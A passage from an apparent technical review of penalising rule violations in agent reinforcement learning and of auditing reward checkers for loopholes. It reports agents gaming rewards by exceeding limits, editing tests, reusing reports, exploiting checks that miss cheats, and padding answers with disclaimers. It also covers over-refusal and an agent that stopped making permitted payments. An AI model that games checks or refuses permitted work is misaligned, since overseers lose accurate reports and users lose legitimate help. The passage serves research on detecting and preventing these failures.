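In one API task, an agent completed 0.708 of the work with 9 requests, and all of it when a looser limit allowed 17. Suppose the stricter limit is 9, no agent can complete more than 0.708 of the work within it, and the reward equals the share of work completed. Ignoring the limit then earns 1, which is 0.292 more than obeying it. A penalty of λ = 0.2 reduces the reward for ignoring the limit to 0.8, which is still more than obeying it earns. A penalty of λ = 0.4 reduces it to 0.6, so obeying the limit is better.

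Setting λ just above the certified gap would be risky. The real gap may be larger, because the calculated upper limit can be higher than V_c and the reference violation may earn less than V_s. Shen used λ = 1 throughout, which no gap could exceed because the reported scores lie between 0 and 1. There was no budget or dual update, so λ could not swing or drift. But the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, so a rollout that has already broken a rule loses nothing more by breaking others.

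The experiments used over 800 certified tasks, which language models had placed in realistic work settings, at an estimated cost of two cents per task. Inventing new kinds of rules was harder. Of the 24 new workflows that language models proposed, only 7 passed verification.

### Training with and without the penalty

Shen trained the model with GRPO, once on task reward alone and once with the penalty added, and tested both policies on 24 API tasks. Each task had a version with a strict request limit and one with a loose limit, and each policy attempted each version twice. A violation counts as profitable if it earned more than any strategy that follows the rules could.

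| API tasks | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit: any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Strict limit: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Strict limit: safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Strict limit: real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Loose limit: real work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward alone made the agent better at the job but much worse at keeping the limit. The agent did get more work done, so a developer who measured only output would have seen steady progress. In another comparison, the trained agent broke the limit in 32 of 36 attempts on nine API tasks where the starting model had never broken it.

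With the penalty, the agent stayed within the limit in 91.7% of attempts. All three policies reached the minimum goal every time, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Under the loose limit, the penalised agent used the additional requests in 94% of attempts and did more work than the starting model, so it had not simply learned to avoid the external service. It did slightly less work there than the agent trained on task reward alone (0.965 against 0.999), a small loss of usefulness. Its four remaining violations gave it no advantage, so they look more like mistakes than shortcuts.

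The penalised agent also rarely broke the rule when it was changed. On 24 new tasks, with three restricted limits and two ways of wording each, it made 1 profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 135 for task-only training and 10 for the starting model. It did less well with a separate limit for each account, which never appeared in training, and broke it in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 78 for task-only training and 33 for the starting model. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

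The validation task shows less benefit. The agent has to repair an artifact, such as a piece of software, and publish a report that the artifact passes its checks. The reward comes from the report, so the agent can score well by reusing an old report or changing the checks. The starting model broke the rules in 1 of 48 attempts, and the agent trained on task reward alone broke them in all 48. As the reported scores rose, actual repair work under loose rules fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

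The penalised agent had no violations in 48 attempts on this task and scored 0.813 on repairs under loose rules. That is far better than task-only training but below the starting model's 0.926, apparently on the same tasks. So the penalty prevented nearly all the damage training would otherwise have done to safety, but it didn't make the agent better at repairs than it was before training.

### When only some of the tasks contain a conflict

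Training mostly on tasks without a conflict does not prevent profitable violations. Shen trained two policies on the same 64 tasks, varying how many had a strict limit. With conflicts in 25% of the mix, the agent made profitable violations in 18.8% of strict API attempts, compared with 81.3% when every task had a conflict. But when training with the 25% mix continued to 128 updates, the rate reached 97.9%. The runs with about 50% and 100% conflicts both ended at 95.8%.

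The other 75% of the tasks probably contributed to this. They were ordinary versions of the same kind of task, with a limit loose enough to allow the extra requests, so they also rewarded the agent for making more requests. The task reward gave the agent no reason to treat the strict versions differently. The result might be different if the other tasks rewarded restraint or involved no external service.

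Flawed tasks occur in commercial training. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults included broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacking, so the share of environments where breaking a rule raised the reward was smaller by an unknown amount. Anthropic reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them.

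### New kinds of rules, and old habits

Shen also tested whether agents trained on resource limits would keep quite different rules. In the changing-evidence tasks, an agent prepares an artifact for release and obtains a validation report and an approval. The owner then changes the validation rule, and a later review replaces the approval. The artifact is still correct, but the agent has to renew both documents before publishing it. All three policies completed all the work on these tasks, so the table shows how often they also kept the rules.

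| Safe completion | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Changing evidence and changing permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The increase from 53.1% to 89.1% is 36 percentage points, but 14 of those reverse the loss from task-only training, so the penalised agent ended 22 points above the starting model. Few violations on these tasks were profitable (6 of 64 attempts after task-only training and 2 with the penalty), so the penalised agent had mainly become more careful about whether its documents were current.

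That care depended heavily on how the task was described. Shen rewrote one set of changing-evidence tasks for four settings, changing only the descriptions and the names of the tools. The penalised agent completed 88% of the warehouse version safely, but only 46% of the public-services version, although the underlying rules were identical. Transfer in the other direction was weaker still. An agent trained with the penalty on validation tasks and tested on new resource tasks broke the limit in 39 of 62 attempts, exactly as often as the starting model. (After task-only training it was 46.)

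The penalty was much less effective on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. Shen took a policy trained on task reward alone and continued training it with and without the penalty. On API tasks, the agent broke the limit in 92% of attempts without the penalty and 71% with it. On a resource-allocation task, the rates were 90% and 65%. Useful work barely changed on the API tasks and rose on the allocation task, so the agent had not stopped doing the tasks.

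One likely reason is that GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and the 128-update run used groups of eight. If each rollout has a 92% chance of breaking the limit, about half of all groups contain no rule-abiding rollout (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.5). Every rollout in such a group loses the same amount, so the penalty cancels out and training favours the most productive violation. Demonstrations of rule-abiding work might help by providing a better example for comparison. More training with the penalty might also have lowered the rates further. Developers therefore have good reason to include the penalty from the beginning.

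Shen acknowledges that stronger models may be safer to begin with, and that nobody has tested whether the harm from task-only training grows with model size. A larger model might also learn the rules more reliably. But its ability to find unrecorded violations would not matter in these experiments, because every violation in the simulated world is recorded. The experiments therefore don't show whether penalties work as well with less complete checkers.

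### A plan validator as the reward

Robot planning offers another exact checker. Fan and colleagues take the reward in *SafeGen-LLM* directly from the class that the VAL validator assigns to a plan:

| Result of the plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal safely | 1 |
| Safe, but misses the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Attempts an action whose preconditions do not hold | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| Breaks a safety rule | −0.9 to −0.6 |
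| Unreadable | −1 |

The reward ranges were meant not to overlap, but those for missed goals and failed preconditions overlap between −0.4 and −0.3. An unsafe plan can never earn more than −0.6, so these tasks contain no reward-context conflict and there is no threshold to calculate.

Within the range for unsafe plans, the reward is higher the later the first violation occurs. If a plan breaks a rule at step 6 and the reference solution has 12 steps, the reward is −0.9 + 0.3 × 6/12 = −0.75. These differences in reward give the model something to learn from even when all its plans fail. Fan and colleagues divide by the length of the reference solution because dividing by the length of the model's own plan would let it score higher by writing shorter plans.

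The models first learned to imitate plans that VAL had approved, then trained with GRPO on the validator's reward. The table averages the results for four kinds of task, with 50 test problems each. The tasks include stacking blocks in a safe order and carrying cars on a ferry.

| Model | Stage | Successful plans | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | After imitation | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | After GRPO | 95.5% | 0.5% |
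| Llama-8B | After imitation | 72% | 6.5% |
| Llama-8B | After GRPO | 85.5% | 2% |

The percentages of unsafe plans are based on small counts, which fell from 8 to 1 in 200 for Qwen and from 13 to 4 in 200 for Llama. Plans that missed the goal also became rarer, so neither model became safer by producing safe but useless plans. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, since neither model solved more than 2% of any kind of problem before it. Fan and colleagues did not train a version with a reward that ignored safety, so the models may have become safer partly because they became better planners.

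VAL stops at the first failure, so a plan that fails on a precondition might have broken a safety rule later. The models' safety also depended somewhat on the format of the problem. Training used only a formal planning language, and when Fan and colleagues gave the Qwen model the same test problems in ordinary English, 8 of 200 plans were unsafe, compared with 1 in the formal language.

### Rules from written policies

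*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses tasks closer to office work. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of three simulated assistants, which handled banking, travel and office tasks. An existing tool compiled each policy into a checker. One rule forbade emails to recipients the user had not named. In the tests, attackers planted instructions in the data the assistants read.

The agent was trained on pairs of its own rollouts. Each pair had a successful rollout that followed the policy and one from the same task that broke it, cut off just after the forbidden action. The agent was trained to prefer the successful one. The share of rollouts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 35.5% to 39.9%. The same checker supplied the training signal and counted the violations, so the drop in violations could reflect gaming. But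 the attack success rate, which the benchmark measures with its own test, also fell, from 12.4% to 0.5%. This gives separate support for the improvement, though Yu had written parts of the policies with these attacks in mind.

Some of the improvement came from the agent taking fewer actions. On the travel tasks that required the agent to change something, completion fell from 64.3% to zero because the agent had stopped creating calendar events. The checker caused some of this avoidance by refusing legitimate payments in the training tasks, so the agent never had a payment approved. Permitted payments in the test fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 rollouts. On a separate airline benchmark, similar training led the agent to make no booking changes in 60 simulated conversations. Yu concludes that such a checker is exact "with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent", and recommends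 first running it on the starting model's successful rollouts to see which legitimate actions it refuses.

Penalising single actions can also make an agent safer without making it passive. In *RLVP*, agents were rewarded for finishing tasks in a terminal, and a rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per rollout, while productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13. But the agents completed only about 10% of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how much usefulness a capable agent would lose.

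Sometimes following the rules is also the best way to do the task. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) scored how well an agent followed a required sequence of tool calls and used that score as half of the reward. The other half was based on whether the answer was correct and how similar the solution was to a reference. On types of task not seen in training, rule-following rose by 17.5 percentage points and correct answers by 38. But the rules came from the correct solution, so the agent could not have earned more reward by breaking them.

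### When the checker misses some violations

If an undetected violation earns more than V_c, the highest reward an agent can earn while keeping the rules, then no value of λ can make keeping them the better choice. This is the simplest case of the concealment problem described earlier.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case with an eight-billion-parameter model. They used an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model also returns the program that tests its answer, and it earns the full reward if the answer passes. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem.

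The checker in this experiment detected only tests that always pass. Without a penalty, the model learned to use them in most rollouts. With a penalty, it stopped using them, but it removed the number check in about 26% of rollouts, up from 1.6% before training. A developer who relied on the checker would have seen no violations. The result was similar for every penalty size Ward and colleagues tried.

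An honest solution in this environment earns the same reward as a successful cheat, so no reward-context conflict explains the cheating. The model cheated because honest solutions are harder to find. The threshold for λ compares the best possible rollouts, which a policy may rarely produce. Ward and colleagues had also made cheats easy to find by first fine-tuning the model on solutions, about 1% of which cheated. Khalifa and colleagues had found that after training on so few examples, reinforcement learning raised two models' cheating rates above 96%.

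A similar problem occurred in commercial training in February 2026. Anthropic was training its Mythos Preview model with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments.

Developers can also use a checker without putting its verdict in the reward. Ward and colleagues added two sets of parameters to the model, let flagged rollouts change only one of them, and deleted that set after training. Cheating with a flagged test still earned the full reward, so the model had no incentive to switch to a cheat that the checker would miss. After the deletion, cheating of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the problems where it could not cheat, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training.

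The method also relied on a second set of coding tasks where cheating was impossible, and all the cheats came from one small environment. The method might work less well if undetected violations were already common, because rollouts containing them would still change the parameters that the developer keeps.

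## Searching a checker for holes before training

Ward and colleagues built their checker to miss certain cheats, so they knew its holes in advance. A team training a real agent has to find the holes in its checker, preferably before a policy exploits them. Most methods for this start with a rollout whose fault is known and test whether the checker detects it.

### An agent that also changes something else

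Suppose someone asks the office agent to move the delivery date of one order to 10 May. The agent does this, but also changes the payment terms of a different order from 30 days to 60. A test that checks only the first order's delivery date will report success despite the change to the second order.

Program specifications distinguish a *postcondition*, which states what must be true at the end, from a *frame condition*, which states what must stay as it was. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the graders of two sets of agent tasks enforce the frame condition. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and messages. WorkArena uses forms and catalogues in ServiceNow, a business software platform.

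Abrich adapted *mutation testing*, in which programmers deliberately put faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. He took a benchmark's own correct solution, made one edit by hand and ran the result from a fresh start. The edit left out some of the work, changed a requested value or made an unrequested change. A separate check read the stored data before the grader ran. Abrich counted a pass from the grader as a confirmed error only if this check showed that the edit had had the wrong effect.

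In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich's edited version sent the last one twice, and it still passed the tests. The tests match requests to expected shares by recipient, so two requests to the same person count as one.

Abrich repeated the final change in 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates. The repeat added a recorded change in five templates, and the tests for two of those accepted the duplicate. Adding one line to each template's tests to count the new records closed both loopholes without rejecting any correct run.

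WorkArena has a check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, and the grader reads that flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. (Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons, so they are not evidence for or against the fault.) When the grader ran after every field entry, it caught 16 of 24 extra changes but gave full reward to the eight runs that filled in a text or reference field last. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the fault in all 12 cases tested.

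Neither grader passed a run that Abrich had confirmed as missing requested work or containing a wrong value. Both seem much better at checking the requested work than at detecting extra changes. However, Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so his counts show that such loopholes exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

He also didn't train a policy, so it's unknown whether one would learn to exploit them. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the payment task, and their formulas give the duplicate the same full reward as the correct run. Equal rewards would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. A policy would have a reason to send them if it could not tell whether a request had gone through. If one request in ten silently fails, sending one works 90% of the time and sending two works 99% of the time, so sending two would earn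 more reward on average from a grader that ignores duplicates.

A checker can also be wrong because the simulated tools do not behave as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared tools in four benchmarks with their descriptions. In a benchmark that simulates health records, the tool reports that every change succeeded although no record ever changes, and the grader relies on that report. In a phone-company benchmark, a tool's description allows extra data only on active lines, but the code that enforces this rule was disabled. On test paths built to isolate the fault, the grader rewarded every run that added data to a suspended line, and it failed the runs when the tool was repaired to refuse. An agent trained on such a path would be rewarded for ignoring a rule in the tool's description.

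### SafeAudit and its uncovered rate

Abrich's edits all came from one person. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to produce unsafe situations in bulk. Its system, SafeAudit, looks for situations that existing safety benchmarks leave out.

A model first receives the list of tools and proposes sequences of calls, each with a step where something could go wrong. It then turns each sequence into a realistic request. In one example, a user asks an agent to forward the quarterly accounts to "the billing head". The contact search returns an outside contractor and an employee. The agent picks the first match, which is the contractor, and sends them the confidential accounts. The user intended no harm, and each call looks normal on its own.

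To decide whether a benchmark already covers a situation, Chen and colleagues convert the benchmark into rules. For each of its test cases, a model writes an instruction beginning with MUST or MUST NOT that would prevent the failure. A selection step reduces these to between 7 and 20 rules per environment. The agent then attempts the new cases with the rules in its instructions, and a model judge labels its behaviour. The *uncovered rate* is:

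uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after every rule has been tried / all generated cases

The table averages the results over four environments for each benchmark, with 500 generated cases per environment.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Working through sequences of tool calls helped SafeAudit average 45% over all 12 environments with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, compared with 23% when a model only listed unsafe behaviours. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but all 12 of their AgentHarm results are below 20%.

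The uncovered rate also doesn't measure the share of all unsafe behaviour that a benchmark misses, because the prompt told the generator to discard situations that simple rules would prevent, which pushes the rate up. The rate depends on how well the agent follows rules and on which model is the judge. In the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 56% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-5, and replacing the judge with GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate to 46%. The rate is most useful for comparing search methods on the same agent, and the individual cases are more valuable than the percentage.

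### What coverage can and cannot show

One confirmed miss proves that a checker has a hole, but a search cannot prove that no holes remain, because nobody has a complete list of unsafe behaviours to compare against. Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose as they added cases and then levelled off. That could mean the search was nearly complete, or that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases.

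Finding no missed violations in a test puts an upper limit on the checker's miss rate, but only for cases like those tested. With 500 independent cases, that limit is about 0.6% at 95% confidence. Even if the policy's rollouts resembled the test cases at first, a 0.6% rate would mean about 1.5 undetected violations in every 256 rollouts. If training reinforces these violations, the test cases become less representative of the policy's rollouts over time.

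An audit can miss a fault that its rules cover if none of its tests expose the fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in tools to measure their method. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, one of their rules covered the fault, but no test call exposed it. An audit should therefore report which rules its tests triggered as well as how many rules it has.

### Audits of code checkers

Auditing is easiest for code, because running a wrong program beside a correct one often exposes the error. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program many deliberately odd inputs to find those it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed checkers for mathematics answers, tool calls and short programs, comparing a deliberately faulty version of each with a stricter one. The faulty versions accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs, respectively. Ray then added checks to the tool-call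 version one at a time.

| Checks on a tool call, added in order | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87% |
| Tool name is correct | 75% |
| Argument values are correct | 37% |
| No extra fields | 25% |
| No duplicate fields | 12% |
| Nothing outside the tool call | 0% |

Checking the argument values made the biggest difference. For an agent that sends email, those values include the recipient and the text, where most of the harm would be. A simple search through ready-made answers always found an exploit in the faulty mathematics and tool-call checkers within four attempts.

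The final 0% covers only the cases Ray generated, and Ray wrote both versions of the checker. A perfect rejection rate can also be meaningless. An existing open-source validator rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. An audit also needs correct examples, to show that the checker doesn't reject everything.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with known fixes. A language model wrote patches meant to pass each task's tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the known fix and compared their behaviour. In 22.4% of tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the known fix. The paper's first version reported 28.6% (14 tasks), but in three of those tasks the supposed exploit was the correct fix.

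The rate depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 22.4%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% on the same tasks, or 32.0% when it could not see part of the known fix. Different behavior isn't always wrong, so a stricter count includes only differences on inputs that the task description mentions. With the fix partly visible, that count gives 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

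Repairs to a checker need testing too. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of the tests that ran without problems rejected the correct fix. In one set of repairs, a model judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan also corrupted correct outputs in known ways, much as Abrich did. This exposed loose grading in 5 of 40 science tasks, none of which his model attackers had exploited. Attacks and planted errors find different holes, so it is worth using both.

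One round of repair is rarely enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits in 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks and notes that blocking one exploit can leave others open. In its method, a weaker model repeatedly searches for exploits and repairs the checker. According to Rajan, this cut a stronger model's attack success rate on one benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

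### Comparing rollouts to spot a hack

A team can also look for exploits in rollouts that the starting model has produced. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether models find exploits better when they see several rollouts together. They used 517 synthetic coding sessions, which three software engineers reviewed. Of these, 249 were honest and the rest contained 54 kinds of hack.

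GPT-5.2, the best of six models at detecting hacks, scored 45% when it read sessions one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. These scores are F1 averages, which also count false alarms, so 63% isn't the share of hacks it caught. The models were fairly good at recognising edited tests and hard-coded answers but poor at recognising hacks that depend on context, such as misuse of a tool or of leaked information. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the session had accepted the result.

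GRPO already produces several rollouts per task, so such groups are easy to collect. But Deshpande and colleagues found that models identified hacks better when most of the group was honest, so comparison should work best before training or early in it. Once a policy uses the same exploit in nearly every rollout, few honest rollouts remain for comparison. Reading the starting model's rollouts also won't reveal an exploit that model never uses.

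### What carries over to safety checks

Abrich's method carries over most directly. When a task changes stored data, the reference answer can be the requested change with everything else left as it was, and a program can check this without judging harm. The comparison has to ignore timestamps and allow for tasks with several acceptable results. Otherwise it will raise false alarms, and false alarms helped teach Yu's banking agent to stop making permitted payments.

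Checks for confidential information are harder to test, because no reference reply shows every harmless way to answer a supplier. A team can partly avoid this problem by adding leaks to clean replies itself. If it adds a sentence saying that the premium model costs "a little under twice the basic one", it knows that the reply leaks a price. It can then write the same leak as a table, a hint or two separate emails. The team can also change only the recipient. A price list may be fine to send to the finance director but harmful to send to the supplier, so a checker that gives both emails the same score is ignoring the recipient.

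There is no such substitute for Rajan's comparison with a known fix. That comparison showed that three apparent exploits were correct solutions, but a person may have to judge a disputed leak. Some harm also leaves no trace in the simulated system. If a supplier uses the leaked prices in a negotiation months later, nothing changes in the agent's mailbox.

### A procedure for a team

1. List the harms the checker should catch and the things that must not change. For each one, note which evidence the checker reads and whether the agent can alter that evidence.
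2. Collect successful, harmless rollouts and, as Yu recommends, confirm that the checker passes them. Include legitimate actions that look risky, such as a permitted payment.
3. Add one harm at a time to these rollouts, in several forms. Run each version in a fresh copy of the environment, and confirm the harm by reading the stored data or by having a person read the message.
4. Run the checker and record misses and false alarms separately for each kind of harm. An overall error rate can hide a form of harm that the checker always misses.
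5. Have a model attack the checker, using one at least as capable as the policy if possible, and repeat the attack several times. Use a SafeAudit-style generator to find further unsafe situations, and run the resulting rollouts through the checker.
6. Read groups of unflagged rollouts from the starting model. Repair first the holes that this model already falls into, since a policy is likely to exploit those soonest.
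7. After each repair, rerun every harmful and harmless example, then attack again. If a hole cannot be closed, remove the action from the agent's options.
8. Keep some kinds of harm out of the repair work and use them only to test the finished checker.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained for agent work, describes a similar approach. The developers added checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and databases. In the coding environments, they also ran a "hack agent" to search for exploits, fixed what it found, and repeated the process until it found none. The agent uncovered many exploits that they had not seen in earlier training. They still inspected rollouts throughout training in case the policy found shortcuts the search had missed.

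The procedure's main weakness is that it finds only the holes its designers can describe. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich tried was repeating the agent's last action. When he ran the repaired tests on 13 older agent runs that had passed the original tests, he found that one agent had added songs to a queue, as asked, but had also started playing music. Both versions of the tests accepted this, and none of his edits would have revealed the hole.

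Two teams that search separately can estimate how many holes they have missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 holes, the second finds 10, and four are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's holes. If it also found a third of all holes, there are 30, and neither team found 12 of them. The true number is probably higher, because holes that are obvious to one team tend to be obvious to the other.

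## Testing claims that safety rose without loss of usefulness

A *trade-off claim* is a claim about how much usefulness a given gain in safety costs, including the claim that it costs none. Suppose a developer trains the office agent under a limit on leaks and reports that leaks fell from 20% to 5% of replies, while the agent still answered 90% of suppliers. These numbers support a claim of free safety only if four premises hold:

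1. Something other than the training checker measured the leaks.
2. The usefulness tests included tasks that the penalty could affect. A penalty for leaks might make the agent refuse suppliers who ask about prices, and a mathematics test would never reveal this.
3. The comparison was fair. Both agents started from the same model, trained for equally long and faced the same test tasks, and the developer tuned the old method as carefully as the new one.
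4. The fall in leaks was larger than chance would produce, and the usefulness test was large enough to detect a loss that matters.

Even an independent measure can understate the harm a model does in ordinary use if the model behaves better on inputs that look like a test. An average over all tasks can also hide a loss of usefulness that affects only some kinds of task.

### Frontiers and cheap baselines

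One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as safe and at least as useful, and better on at least one of the two. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates. A developer can usually move along the frontier by changing the penalty, which raises safety and lowers usefulness, or the reverse. To show that safety rose without loss of usefulness, the developer has to reach a point beyond the old frontier.

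One measurement of leaks and usefulness per method is rarely enough to test such a claim. If the new agent leaks in 5% of replies and answers 80% of suppliers, and the old one leaks in 10% and answers 90%, the new method may be better or merely stricter. Training agents with each method at several penalty levels would show which method answers more suppliers at the same leak rate.

Refusing every task is a good baseline because any developer can do it, and it produces no leaks and no answers. A developer can also refuse a random share s of an existing agent's tasks, which multiplies both leaks and answers by 1 − s. With s = 0.75, an agent that leaks in 20% of replies and answers 90% of suppliers would instead leak in 5% of replies and answer 22.5% of suppliers. A training method that does no better than random refusal has taught the agent nothing about which tasks are dangerous.

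A second baseline is the untrained model with an added instruction to be careful. The instruction takes minutes to write, so a trained policy should do clearly better than this baseline.

### Paired tests and seeds

Most comparisons give two policies the same test items. Items on which both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about which policy is better, so a paired test uses only the rest. Let b be the number of items that only the new policy handles safely, and c the number that only the old one does. If the policies are equally safe, each of these items is like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as b to c would be. If c = 0, the probability is:

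p = 2 × 0.5ᵇ

A split of 3 to 0 gives p = 0.25, and 6 to 0 gives p = 0.03. So even a policy that never does worse than the other needs six extra successes to get p below the usual 0.05 threshold.

This test accounts for chance in the choice of test items but not in training. A number called the *seed* determines the many random choices made during training, so researchers repeat training with several seeds to see how much the result varies. When Han trained with unmodified scores from the Jev model, a harm budget lowered harmful responses by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 percentage points in three runs. A developer who had done only one run could have reported a large effect or almost none.

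The average reduction was 3.5 points. Han's 95% interval, which comes from resampling the test prompts, runs from 2.5 to 4.6 points. If we instead treat each training run as one observation, the interval runs from −3.7 to 10.7 points. Three runs are too few to estimate an average well when they vary this much.

Before training, researchers should also commit to a test set, a main measure of usefulness, and a rule for choosing a *checkpoint* (a saved version of the policy). Han's results show why the choice of test set matters.

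### Two refusal rates in *Safety as a Budget*

The table shows harm and over-refusal for the model that Han trained on requests with images. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless requests that the model declined. The last two rows are averages of three runs.

| Policy | Harmful responses | Over-refusal on 100 held-out queries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| Starting model with a safety prompt | 5.0% | 25% |
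| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budget with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The reduction in harm is well supported. The judge labelled about 1,025 of the 1,037 adversarial prompts for each policy. Over three seeds, the budget removed 168 harmful responses that standard GRPO had produced and added 40 new ones. The 95% interval for the reduction is 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points.

Han also used the judge's labels to correct the training scores, so an outside check is valuable. Han had one person label 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge still missed 28% of the responses the person considered harmful, and 19% of the responses it called harmful were false alarms. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's overall harm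 rate of 9.9% was close to the person's 11.2%.

Han then projected the person's labels onto every policy. For one pair of runs, this gave harm rates of 13.6% with uncorrected scores and 8.2% with corrected ones, compared with the judge's 12.7% and 7.1%. However, the projection appears to assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every policy, so it would miss a policy that had moved towards harm the judge overlooks. A second, stricter judge, which could also see the images, offers some further support. It found a similar fall, from 20.8% to 12.6%.

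Han's reporting on usefulness is confusing. Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on the 100 held-out queries, yet Han reports in the abstract that it stayed at or below 2% on 400 benign queries. The 400 appear to combine these 100 with 300 safe situations from another benchmark, where the policies refused less than 1%. That would mean four refusals in the first set and at most two in the second, or no more than 1.5% of the 400, which is consistent with the abstract.

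Both figures are correct, but the one for the 100 queries is more relevant because those queries are harmless requests that look risky, where a safety penalty is likely to cause refusals. Adding 300 easier items hides most of the effect. The same pooling lowers the safety prompt's over-refusal rate from 25% to 7.3%.

It is unclear whether the harm budget really raised over-refusal from 1.3% to 4.0%. The difference is about three queries in a typical run, and even if three queries became refusals and none changed the other way, p would be 0.25. Across the three runs, refusals rose from 4 to 12, but the runs used the same 100 queries, so these refusals are not independent. In the runs with Jev, over-refusal was 3.0% without a budget and 2.7% with one, so a harm budget does not always increase refusals.

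Usefulness may have fallen even if the measured change could be due to chance. To claim that nothing was lost, a developer should state the largest acceptable loss beforehand and show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss lies below it. This is called a *non-inferiority test*. Suppose the largest acceptable increase in over-refusal is two percentage points, the true increase is zero, and the two policies respond differently to 4% of queries. The developer would need about 620 queries to have an 80% chance of passing, over six times as many as Han held out.

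Han also checked general ability on 300 questions from MMBench, a test of image understanding. Scores hardly changed, and no policy refused a question. However, a penalty for harmful help would probably not affect answers to such questions, so these results are weak evidence about whether safety training reduced usefulness. The judge also didn't rate how helpful the safe answers were, so an answer that didn't refuse but contained very little information would count as a success.

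The comparison with a safety prompt is the most informative. Han instructed the untrained model to decline harmful requests, which alone lowered harmful responses to 5.0%, almost the same as the trained policy's 4.8%. On the unseen HADES attacks, the prompted model was slightly better, at 12.4% against 12.8%. But it refused a quarter of the benign queries (95% interval roughly 17–34%). The interval for 4 refusals in 100 is 2–10%.

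Combining the other methods doesn't match the trained policy either. Sending a random 11% of requests to the prompted model and the rest to a standard GRPO policy would give 4% over-refusal but about 8.5% harmful responses. Han's policy is therefore well beyond the frontier formed by the other methods in the table. The increase in refusals was small and may have been zero, but the test was too small to establish that there was no increase.

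### Three extra cases in DreamGuard

A *runtime guardrail* checks each action an agent proposes and can block it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds one around a small network that keeps a running summary of the task, predicts the state after the proposed action, and estimates both immediate danger and risk that has built up over several steps. No agent was trained against this guardrail, so the experiments don't show whether one would learn to evade it.

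In the main live test, an agent built on GPT-5.1 attempted 100 cases, 48 unsafe and 52 benign. Lin and colleagues tested seven guardrails and reported the results as percentages. The table below gives the corresponding counts for five of them.

| Guardrail | Safe outcomes in 48 unsafe cases | Useful outcomes in 52 benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
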